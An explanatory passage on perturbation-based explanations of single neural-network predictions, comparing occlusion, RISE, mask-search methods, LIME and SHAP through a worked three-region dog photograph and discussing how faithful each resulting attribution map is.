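# Perturbation-based explanations of single neural network predictions, and how faithful they are

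## What is a perturbation-based explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A perturbation-based explanation accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model by altering the input and recording how the output changes. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph "dog", and its confidence drops sharply when the animal is covered but stays the same when the lawn is covered, then the animal mattered to the prediction and the lawn probably did not. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no theory of what happens inside the model. The models that most need explaining are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Their weights are numbers set during training, often millions of them, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why this photograph got this label.

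Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether an image classification network locates the object it labels or just uses the surroundings. They slid a grey square over test photographs and recorded the network's output at each position. In one photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball".

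Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identify this inference with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where some factor is present with an otherwise similar case where it is absent. They count 26 existing explanation methods that simulate removal, and find that three choices define each method: how to remove part of the input, which model behaviour to observe, and how to summarise the results. Methods that seem unrelated sometimes differ in only one of these choices. Most of the 26 produce *local explanations*, which explain single predictions, rather than global ones, which describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

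### Terms and notation

For a network f and an image x, the *target score* is the single number being explained. In classification it is usually the probability of the predicted class or that class's logit, the raw value the network computes before a last step turns the values for all classes into probabilities that sum to one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, add the condition that the class stays fixed while the input changes. If "tennis ball" becomes the top label, the target score is still the score for "Pomeranian". The choice between probability and logit also matters, because a part of the image can affect the logits considerably but barely change the probability. In a network with two classes, for example, reducing the gap between their logits from 6 to 4 lowers the predicted class's probability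 only from about 0.998 to 0.982.

A *unit* is a part of the input that the method hides or shows as a whole. It can be a single pixel, but a photograph has far too many pixels for anyone to read a result for each. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, for images and words for text. Only the explanation is expressed in these units, and the network still computes with the same kind of numbers as before.

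A *mask* records which units are visible. With three units, the mask 110 means that the first two are visible and the third is hidden. Most networks accept only complete inputs, so each hidden unit has to be filled with a *replacement value* (much of the literature calls it the baseline). Researchers have used black, grey, a blur of the original, random noise and content from a generative model. None of these is quite the same as absence, because the network still receives some content in place of the hidden unit, even if it is only a black patch.

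Now write v(S) for the target score when only the units in the set S are visible:

v(S) = f(x_S, r)

Here x_S is the visible part of the original image and r is the replacement value everywhere else. The value v is the ordinary prediction when every unit is visible, and the score for an input made up only of replacement values when none is.

An *attribution map* reduces v to one importance score per unit, and for images people draw it as a heatmap. Some reduction is unavoidable because d units allow 2^d masks, which is 1,024 for ten units and more than a quadrillion for fifty. The map therefore leaves out most of what v contains, and v itself depends on the choice of units, target score and replacement value. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions.

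Gradient methods compute the derivative of the target score with respect to each pixel, in effect an infinitesimal perturbation, which requires access to the network's internals. A perturbation method only needs to submit inputs and read the outputs, so it works on any classifier, including one available only through an interface.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model does, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two or never say which one they are measuring.

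Ribeiro and colleagues built a case where the more sensible-looking explanation would be unfaithful. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on just 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" where there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" elsewhere, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. It therefore classifies a husky in the snow as a wolf. A heatmap highlighting the animal's muzzle and ears would be an unfaithful explanation of that prediction, because they had little or nothing to do with it, even though most people would find this heatmap more sensible than one highlighting the snow.

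In the experiment, 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning looked at ten of the classifier's predictions, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a cue it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small, and the students' reactions could not by themselves establish that the explanations were faithful. The set-up is better evidence, because the experimenters had planted the cue and checked on fresh photographs that the classifier followed it.

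People's reactions to an explanation can be a misleading guide to its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words as important whenever the model is right, and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. If people could tell whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

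The same objection applies to scoring a highlight by how closely it matches what human annotators marked, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists as a common way to quantify plausibility. Annotators mark what ought to matter for the task. An explanation can match their marks perfectly, and even be correct about the world, but still be unfaithful because the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) derives this possibility from the standard definition of faithfulness.

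Many uses of explanations require faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues mention a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looking for the spurious cue behind an error. They also discuss lenders in the United States, who must by law give the principal reasons when they refuse someone a loan. In each case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation misleads people and makes them more confident. Jacovi and Goldberg think that being both convincing and unfaithful may be the worst case for an explanation, and give the example of a judge reading a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

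Researchers disagree somewhat about what a faithful explanation must describe accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg say the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues say its behaviour on a particular input. Behaviour seems the safer standard for perturbation methods, since they measure only behaviour. Nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on differing assumptions.

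Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. A yes-or-no verdict is not very useful because a heatmap is an approximation that loses information by design, so there will always be some input on which it misrepresents the model.

### Concepts instead of regions

A map of regions cannot explain some kinds of behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of any one patch doesn't explain the label. A *concept-level explanation* uses units of meaning, such as "sepia" or "striped fur". Researchers usually represent a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and then estimate how much the concept affected a given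 output. Networks do seem to contain something like concepts. Zeiler and Fergus found internal components that respond to dogs' faces, and one that responds to grass in the background.

A concept-based explanation can complement a heatmap. A heatmap can highlight a tiger's flank without showing whether the network relied on the stripes, the colour or the outline, and a concept could identify which. Sarpong and Commey accordingly treat concept methods as a complementary research programme. But the two explanations compete when people offer both as the reason for the same prediction. If the heatmap highlights the dog and the leading concept is "grass", the reader has to decide which to believe. Concept-based explanations can also be unfaithful, because a concept can be prominent inside a network but have little effect on its output. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the most active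 component in the layer they examined responded to faces, while the classifier's output depended on the dog.

### Three regions, eight scores

Knowing v still leaves much undecided, as this small example shows. A network labels a photograph "dog" with probability 0.95. The photograph has three regions: the dog's head (A), the dog's body (B) and the grass (C). The table gives the target score for each of the eight possible masks. The numbers are invented.

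| Visible regions | Mask (A, B, C) | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 000 | 0.10 |
| A (head) | 100 | 0.80 |
| B (body) | 010 | 0.70 |
| C (grass) | 001 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 110 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 101 | 0.85 |
| B and C | 011 | 0.80 |
| A, B and C | 111 | 0.95 |

Unlike the wolf classifier, this network relies on the animal. The grass alone scores 0.10, the same as an empty image. The head alone scores 0.80 and the body alone 0.70, which are increases of 0.70 and 0.60 over an empty image. Together they raise the score by only 0.80, less than the sum of 1.30, because the two regions are partly redundant and either one provides most of the evidence for "dog".

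So how important is the head? One natural answer comes from taking it out of the full image:

v(ABC) − v(BC) = 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15

Another comes from putting it into an empty one:

v(A) − v(none) = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70

Covert and colleagues find that existing methods use both calculations. The table also shows that the head adds 0.20 to an image that shows only the body and 0.75 to one that shows only the grass, and all four figures are correct.

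The same two calculations for every region give two different attribution maps:

| Region | Drop when removed from the full image | Rise when added to an empty image |
|---|---|---|
| A (head) | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| B (body) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C (grass) | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 0.30 | 1.30 |

Both columns rank the parts of the image in the same order, but assign them different importance. The grass is a third as important as the head when measured by removal, but has no importance when measured by addition, because it raises the score only when some of the dog is also present. Neither column sums to 0.85, the difference between the scores of the full image and the empty one.

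Removal gives the head and the body such low values because each can partly substitute for the other. If they had been completely redundant, with v(AC) and v(BC) both at 0.95, removal would have given each of them zero, even though hiding both lowers the score to 0.10. Covert and colleagues warn of this problem for groups of correlated features, where each feature looks negligible when removed alone but the prediction may depend on the group. This is also why we could say only that the lawn in the opening example *probably* did not matter. An unchanged score after hiding one part is weak evidence that the part is unimportant when another part could have the same effect.

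Whether a heatmap that puts 0.15 on the head is faithful depends on what the 0.15 is supposed to mean. It is exactly right as the effect of hiding only the head, but badly wrong as a prediction of the effect of hiding the head when the body is also hidden, which is 0.75. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring faithfulness in general does not determine which of these meanings to test or which masks to include in the test, and that two reasonable measures of faithfulness can therefore rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

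## How does hiding parts of an image produce an attribution map?

In the three-region photograph, the dog's head can contribute 0.15 or 0.70 to the score, depending on what else is visible. A method that gives each region one number therefore needs rules for which masks to run and how to combine the resulting scores, and it can test only a tiny fraction of the possible masks on a real photograph. Occlusion hides one patch at a time. RISE averages over thousands of random masks. A third group of methods searches for a small region that is enough to produce the prediction by itself.

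### Occlusion

Occlusion is the sliding-square test from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. The importance of patch i is the drop in the target score when the square covers that patch:

a(i) = v(everything) − v(everything except i)

In the example, these are the drops already calculated: 0.15 for the head, 0.10 for the body and 0.05 for the grass.

Besides the replacement value, the user chooses the size of the square and how far it moves at each step. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) compared their own method with occlusion, for which they used a 64-by-64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the square has 21 positions in each direction, so occlusion takes 441 runs of the network, plus one for the intact image.

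The size of the square can greatly affect the attribution map. A square big enough to cover both the head and the body would lower the score from 0.95 to 0.10. That drop of 0.85 is more than three times the sum of the two separate drops. Occlusion underrates redundant regions because it only tests images that are nearly complete. It uses only four of the eight scores in the example.

### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides many random parts of the image at once and credits each pixel with the scores of the masked images in which it was visible.

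Petsiuk and colleagues start with a 7 by 7 grid and make each cell visible with probability one half. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, so that the mask fades gradually from visible to hidden, and shift it by a random amount of up to one cell. Multiplying the image by this mask turns the hidden parts black. The network then scores the masked image. They repeat this with new masks, using 4,000 for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50.

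The grid is coarse because masks that switch single pixels on and off can change a network's output sharply through tiny changes in pixel values, and because there are far too many such masks to sample well. A 7-by-7 grid still allows about 560 trillion masks, but a few thousand are enough for a usable average.

With N masks M₁ to M_N, the importance of pixel i is

S(i) ≈ (1 / pN) × Σ v(M_k) × M_k(i)

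Here M_k(i) is 1 if mask k shows pixel i and 0 if it hides it, with values in between where the mask fades. Only masks that show the pixel contribute to the sum, and on average there are pN of them, so dividing by pN gives a mean. If we ignore the fading, as Covert and colleagues do in their derivation, S(i) is the mean prediction when pixel i is visible.

The example is small enough to run all eight masks. The head is visible in four of them, with scores of 0.80, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95:

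| Region | Mean score when visible (RISE) | Mean score when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (head) | 0.875 | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| B (body) | 0.838 | 0.463 | 0.375 |
| C (grass) | 0.675 | 0.625 | 0.050 |

The body now scores almost as high as the head, because RISE includes the images in which only one of them is visible. The grass barely matters but still scores 0.675, because a region with no effect would get the average score over all masks, here 0.65, rather than zero. That average differs from image to image, so a RISE score of 0.6 could belong to the most important region of one photograph and to an irrelevant region of another. A heatmap doesn't show this difference, since its colours usually run from the lowest score on the map to the highest.

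Subtracting the mean score when the region is hidden, as in the last column, makes zero mean that revealing the region has no effect on average. The difference also relates RISE to the two calculations in the previous section. The 0.45 for the head is the average of the four effects of adding it: 0.70 to an empty image, 0.20 to the body, 0.75 to the grass and 0.15 to both. The difference approaches the occlusion score of 0.15 as p approaches 1, because nearly everything else is visible, and approaches 0.70 as p approaches 0. The choice of p therefore changes what the map measures.

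Sampling adds noise. Suppose we draw only four masks and get 100, 101, 001 and 011. The formula divides each sum by pN = 2, so the head gets (0.80 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.825, the body 0.40, and the grass (0.85 + 0.10 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.875. The grass comes first only because it was visible in three of the four masks. With 4,000 masks, each cell is visible in about 2,000, give or take 32, which is an error of under 2 per cent. But differences between regions can be small too. Petsiuk and colleagues show maps where noise remains in the background, and report that it is worst when an image contains objects of varying sizes.

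RISE did better than occlusion on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, when the two were compared by insertion score. This score is higher when restoring pixels in the claimed order of importance brings the prediction back sooner. With ResNet50, RISE scored 0.727 and occlusion 0.662. The scores from three runs of RISE differed by less than 0.001, but each is an average over the whole dataset, so their agreement is little evidence of how noisy any one map is.

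The maps can help find mistakes. ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. RISE needs only a score, so they also applied it to a captioning model, using the probability of a word such as "horse" as the score.

### Searching for one mask

Instead of averaging over masks, one can search for the best one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel u a value m(u) between 0 (fully blurred) and 1 (untouched) and adjust all the values together by gradient descent. They define two searches, which they call games. The deletion game looks for a small region whose removal destroys the prediction:

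minimise λ × (hidden area) + v(m)

The preservation game looks for a small region that keeps the prediction alive when everything else is blurred:

minimise λ × (visible area) − v(m)

The constant λ sets the penalty per unit of area. If each region in the example counts as one unit, the preservation game selects the head alone for any λ between 0.10 and 0.70. Between 0.05 and 0.10 it adds the body, below 0.05 it keeps the whole image, and above 0.70 it keeps nothing.

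For any λ below 0.425, the deletion game hides the head and the body together, because the drop in score to 0.10 outweighs the penalty for hiding two units. It never hides the head alone. Unlike occlusion, the search can reveal that each region compensates for the loss of the other, because it can hide both at once.

A mask for a 224-by-224 image has about 50,000 adjustable values. With this much freedom, the search can settle on any pattern that lowers the score while hiding little of the image, whether or not the pattern covers the object. Neural networks can respond strangely to finely structured patterns, so drawing one often takes less masking than hiding the evidence. For a photograph of a cup, Fong and Vedaldi's unconstrained search produced swirls along the rim. For another photograph, it left a pole in place and put sharp-edged shapes in the sky. Both masks removed the correct label,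 so they reveal something about the network, but very little about what it uses in ordinary photographs, which never contain such patterns.

Fong and Vedaldi therefore restrict the search. The mask has only 28 by 28 values, enlarged to the size of the image. It has to work on average when it shifts by up to three pixels, and a further term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels:

minimise λ₁ Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σ |∇m(u)|^β + average of v(m) over shifts

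The first sum is the hidden area and the second measures roughness, with λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3. The search runs for 300 iterations. Each needs the gradient of the network's output, so the method does not work on a model available only through an interface.

The resulting masks are often smaller than the object. The mask for a Pekinese dog covered only its face, and the mask for a truck covered only the upper half. Anyone can check whether these regions matter to the network by editing the photograph. Blurring a box chosen from the truck's mask sharply lowered the score for "truck", but blurring a box over the rear bumper, which a competing method had highlighted, raised it from 0.717 to 0.850.

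The remaining difficulty is λ. Its value decides how large the mask is, as the example shows, and nothing about the network says what it ought to be. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that score, area and smoothness are not measured in comparable units, so masks found with different weights have no clear relation to each other. They fix the area instead. For each fraction a of the image, they look for the smooth mask of exactly that area with the highest score:

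m_a = argmax v(m), subject to area(m) = a and m smooth

They then report the smallest area that reaches a chosen score v₀:

a* = min { a : v(m_a) ≥ v₀ }

The method enforces the mask's area by sorting its values from smallest to largest and penalising their distance from a target list. For an area of 20 per cent, this list is 80 per cent zeros followed by 20 per cent ones. The mask is smooth because it is built from overlapping soft-edged discs. Each area takes 1,600 iterations, and the method normally uses six areas between 5 and 80 per cent.

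If the allowed area in the example is one region, the search picks the head, since v(A) = 0.80 is higher than v(B) = 0.70 and v(C) = 0.10. If the allowed area is two regions, the search picks the head and the body. The reported region still depends on the threshold v₀. The head is enough for a threshold of 0.80, but 0.90 also requires the body, and 0.95 requires the whole photograph. However, v₀ is easier to interpret than λ.

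Fong and colleagues set the threshold v₀ to the score of the intact image, and in real photographs a small region often reaches it. For a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15 per cent of the image scored higher than the whole. On 98.45 per cent of the ImageNet validation images, larger regions scored at least as high as smaller ones up to a*. Fong and colleagues also argue that one mask describes a whole family of others, because no smaller mask reaches the threshold. If the search has found the best mask at every area, no smaller mask can reach it, by definition. But gradient descent on a neural network cannot guarantee that the search has done so, and in practice they can claim only that it did not find a smaller mask that reaches the threshold.

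To measure accuracy, Fong and colleagues used the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map falls on an object of the right class. On the PASCAL VOC photographs with VGG16, their method scored 88.0 per cent and RISE scored 86.9. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.6. The difference between the two methods is small, and a test against human annotations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

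The search can also hide channels in an intermediate layer instead of pixels, by setting their activations to zero. Fong and colleagues ran it on the 528 channels of one such layer in the GoogLeNet network. For one image, 25 channels were enough to recover the original score. However, readers can't interpret a list of important channels without knowing what each channel responds to.

### Searching for an order

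More recent work divides the image into a few dozen regions and searches over sets of them. The basic approach is greedy search, which LIMA introduced for image regions in 2024. The search starts with every region hidden, reveals whichever one raises the score most, and repeats until the whole image is visible. In the example, it reveals the head first, then the body, then the grass. With n regions, the first step tests n candidates, the second tests n − 1, and so on, so the search tests n(n + 1) / 2 sets in total, or 2,080 when n is 64.

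Greedy search can go wrong at the first step. If the body and the grass together scored 0.92 instead of 0.80, they would be the best pair, but a search that had already revealed the head could reach only 0.90 with two regions. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes two ways of choosing a better starting set.

The first method, CoPAIR, merges neighbouring regions into larger groups, scores each group alone, and then tests pairs of the best ones. The second, TRACE, searches directly for a set of exactly k regions, with k = 8 in the classification experiments. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 regions from 64. TRACE draws 32 sets at random, keeps the 7 with the highest scores, and makes the regions in those 7 more likely to appear in the next draw. After five rounds, it returns the highest-scoring set it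 has found. Greedy search can then rank the remaining regions.

The search therefore has 160 tries to find a good set among billions. Gu and colleagues estimate the chance of finding one that scores at least 80 per cent of the optimum. If 0.5 per cent of all sets are that good, 160 purely random draws find one with probability 0.55. If each round also multiplies the odds of drawing a good set by 1.5, the probability rises to 0.88. Both the 0.5 per cent and the 1.5 are assumptions, and the real values will vary from image to image.

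The tests used correctly classified ImageNet photographs and several networks. The table gives the insertion score, where higher is better, and the deletion score, where lower is better because removing the top-ranked regions first should make the model's confidence in its prediction fall quickly. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, and the version tested here is built on the same ResNet-101 design as the ordinary classifier. PhaseWin is a variant of greedy search that needs less computation.

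| Method | CLIP: insertion | CLIP: deletion | ResNet-101: insertion | ResNet-101: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.450 | 0.111 | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| PhaseWin | 0.569 | 0.050 | 0.804 | 0.148 |
| Greedy | 0.668 | 0.046 | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 0.075 | 0.839 | 0.145 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 | 0.848 | 0.142 |

All the search methods beat RISE by a wide margin on the insertion score. However, they rank regions by maximising the score of the visible regions, which is the same quantity the insertion score measures, while RISE does not optimise it. The comparison therefore shows that searching for a good insertion order produces one, but not that this order explains the network more faithfully.

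The better starting sets bring smaller gains. With CLIP, CoPAIR raises insertion from 0.668 to 0.704 but worsens deletion from 0.046 to 0.075. In the table, every new starting set combined with greedy search has a worse deletion score than greedy search alone, a drawback that the paper's headline figures leave out. The regions that best produce the prediction by themselves apparently differ somewhat from those whose removal hurts it most, as we would expect when an image contains redundant evidence.

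The insertion gain seems to come from the choice of regions. In a separate test on 100 photographs with a larger version of CLIP, greedy search alone scored 0.839. Starting it from random sets of regions lowered the score to about 0.826, while starting it from TRACE's sets raised it to 0.872.

Gu and colleagues also used the regions TRACE selects to correct wrong answers. When a visual question-answering model was wrong about whether an object was present, they showed it only those regions. The answer became correct in 255 of 270 cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. This result is striking for a single mask and possibly useful, but it does not explain why the model answered wrongly when it saw the whole image.

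### Reading the maps

The three approaches make different claims about the same photograph:

| Method | Head | Body | Grass | What the map claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | The score falls by this much if only this region is hidden |
| RISE | 0.875 | 0.838 | 0.675 | The score averages this much over random masks that show this region |
| One-region search | visible | hidden | hidden | This region alone gives the highest score, 0.80 |

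All three rank the head first, and each is correct about what it measures, but readers can draw false conclusions if they mistake one for another. Someone who sees that the searched mask leaves out the body may conclude that the network ignored it, although the body alone scores 0.70. Someone who reads the occlusion scores as shares of the evidence may conclude that the dog accounts for only 0.25 of the prediction.

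It is especially easy to read too much into a mask found by search, because many different small regions may suffice and the search reports only one. Gu and colleagues provide some evidence of this by comparing TRACE's four regions at k = 4 with its top four at k = 8 on the same photographs. On average, only 43 per cent matched. Random sampling probably explains some of the disagreement, but a reader who took the four highlighted regions to be the only evidence would have got a largely different answer from a slightly different setting.

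RISE has a subtler problem because it averages over images that are half black. A region can have a strong effect in those images and almost none in the complete photograph. *DECAF* (You, 2026) tries to separate these two effects. It gradually reveals two versions of an image that differ in one respect, such as the background, and sorts the differences in the model's output along the way into three groups. Differences that agree with the final difference count as evidence, those that oppose it count as contradiction, and those that appear even though the complete images score about the same count as fragility.

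A test of 72 models on photographs with exchanged backgrounds compared cases where the total response was nearly equal but the models' behaviour, measured separately, differed. The largest of the three components matched the behaviour in 96.4 per cent of cases. The size of the response matched it in 35.0 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among three options. These results come from the method's own developer, on cases selected so that size would be uninformative, but they support the narrower point that a large response to a perturbation can mean several things.

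### What the maps cost

Nearly all the cost comes from running the network. The following counts are for one explanation of one image, with the settings given above.

| Method | Runs of the network | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | about 440 | no |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 | no |
| Meaningful Perturbation | about 300 | yes |
| Extremal Perturbations, six areas | about 9,600 | yes |
| Greedy search, 64 regions | about 4,100 | no |
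| TRACE, one set of regions | about 160 | no |
| TRACE, then greedy search | about 3,700 | no |

The count for greedy search is roughly twice the 2,080 sets it has to test, presumably because it scores each set twice, once with the set shown and once with it hidden. Runs that need gradients take longer and use more memory, so the counts are not directly comparable.

Researchers often limit the number of network runs to save computation. You's experiments use 49 runs per image for occlusion and 256 for RISE. With 256 masks, each cell of the RISE grid is visible about 128 times, give or take 8, so the error from uneven sampling alone is around 6 per cent, four times the error with the 4,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used. A poor result for RISE in a comparison may therefore partly reflect the small number of masks.

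A few thousand runs take little time for a small classifier and a 224-by-224 photograph, but they are a serious obstacle in pathology, where a scanned tissue slide contains billions of pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) lists two main practical constraints on perturbation methods. The first is that RISE requires thousands of runs for each slide, and the second is that a black or single-coloured patch looks like no tissue at all, which distorts the resulting map.

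## How do LIME, SHAP and Anchors turn masked inputs into an explanation?

LIME, SHAP and Anchors produce explanations that can predict how the network would respond to masks it has not been run on, whereas an occlusion or RISE map only ranks the regions of a photograph. Each method runs the network on masked inputs and fits a *surrogate*, a simpler function that computes the network's output, or an approximation of it, from the mask. LIME and SHAP use a sum with one number per visible region, while Anchors uses an if-then rule. Anyone can check the surrogate by comparing its predictions with the network's outputs on other masks.

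### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in the paper with the wolves and huskies. For a photograph, it has five steps:

1. Divide the photograph into d superpixels.
2. Draw random masks, by picking how many regions to show and then which ones. Fill the hidden regions with grey.
3. Run the network on each masked image to get the target score v(z) for the mask z.
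4. Weight each mask by its closeness to the intact image, π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²). Here D(z) is the distance from the intact image, and σ is a setting called the *kernel width*.
5. Fit g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d by minimising Σ π(z) × (v(z) − g(z))², with at most K regions in the sum.

Here z_i is the mask's entry for region i, and the coefficients w₁ to w_d are the attribution map. The limit K keeps the explanation short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to 10 for Google's Inception network. LIME chooses the K regions with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. Each Inception explanation took around ten minutes to compute in 2016.

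The three-region photograph has only eight masks, so we can run them all. If they all count equally, the best linear fit is

g = 0.2125 + 0.450 (head) + 0.375 (body) + 0.050 (grass)

The three coefficients equal the differences in the last column of the RISE table because, when all masks have equal weight, both methods compare the mean score with a region to the mean score without it. The fit explains 82 per cent of the variance in the eight scores. For the full image, however, it predicts 0.2125 + 0.450 + 0.375 + 0.050 = 1.09, which is higher than the true score of 0.95 and impossible for a probability.

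Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear surrogate will be faithful if the network is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled masks and showing the result to the user. In the example, the user would see the 82 per cent, which is a useful warning but does not show that the fit is poor for the photograph being explained.

Even a rough fit can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

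### What the settings change

The kernel width decides how much the surrogate depends on nearly complete images. Suppose D² is the number of hidden regions. The example then gives these fits:

| Kernel width σ | Head | Body | Grass | Prediction for the full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.162 | 0.111 | 0.051 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.254 | 0.056 | 0.99 |
| very large | 0.450 | 0.375 | 0.050 | 1.09 |

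As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the occlusion scores of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Like the probability p in RISE, the kernel width therefore affects how much of the image is hidden in the masked inputs that shape the explanation, and nothing about the network determines the right value. With a narrow kernel, the linear model fits the full image well but describes only what happens when very little is hidden.

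Narrow kernels also give most of the sample almost no weight. With σ = 0.25, a mask that hides one region would get a weight of exp(−16), about one nine-millionth of the intact image's weight. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that widths this small make LIME's explanations less stable.

The scores also depend on how the image is segmented. If the software had treated the whole dog as one region, the equally weighted fit would give the dog 0.825, the sum of the old scores for the head and the body. But the grass would fall from 0.050 to 0.025, even though the photograph and the network had not changed. This is because the average would no longer include images showing only the dog's head or only its body, and the grass raises the network's output most in those images.

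LIME samples masks at random, so two runs on the same photograph can disagree. In an extreme case, each run uses only four masks, just enough to determine an intercept and three coefficients, so each surrogate exactly matches the network's outputs on its own masks. A run that draws the full image and the three images with one region hidden gives coefficients of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. A run that draws the empty image and the three images with one region visible gives 0.70, 0.60 and 0.00.

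If the network's score were a sum over regions, the two runs would have agreed, because any sufficiently varied set of masks would give the same coefficients. Reruns therefore disagree both because the surrogate fits poorly and because the sample is small. Using more masks removes the disagreement, but the surrogate still fits poorly. Even when it is fitted to all eight masks, its prediction for the full image is off by 0.14.

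Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, because samples far from the original input get little weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook sources of uncertainty in LIME's fitting, and several groups have since changed how it samples. One variant, GLIME, builds the weights into the sampling, so that fewer model runs go to masks with little weight.

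Khadka and colleagues changed the points used to fit the surrogate. Their method, ABLE, adds a little noise to the input to create neighbours. It then alters each neighbour just enough to flip the predicted class, and alters that new point just enough to flip the class back. The two altered points lie close together on either side of the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. ABLE fits a logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, to many such pairs.

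ABLE was tested on six tabular datasets with three network designs, 18 combinations in all, against LIME and three of its variants. It had the highest fidelity in 16 combinations and ranked best for stability in 12, with 4 ties. The comparison included four versions of ABLE, which gave it more chances to come first, and none of the tests used images. ABLE's coefficients also describe something slightly different, the nearest place where the decision would change, which may be far from an input that the model classifies confidently.

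### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) replaces the free choice of kernel with a set of requirements. As Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, point out, LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of one form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

They then ask which scores φ have three properties:

- Local accuracy: for the intact input, the scores and φ₀ add up to the network's actual output.
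- Missingness: a unit that is absent from the input being explained gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is visible, its score must not fall.

Only one set of scores has all three. These are the Shapley values, which come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. Here the players are regions, and v(S) is what the regions in S earn together:

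φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out region i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. In other words, reveal the regions one at a time in a random order, record how much each one raises the score, and average over all orders. Three regions have six orders:

| Order of appearance | Head adds | Body adds | Grass adds |
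|---|---|---|---|
| head, body, grass | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| head, grass, body | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| body, head, grass | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| body, grass, head | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| grass, head, body | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| grass, body, head | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.042 |

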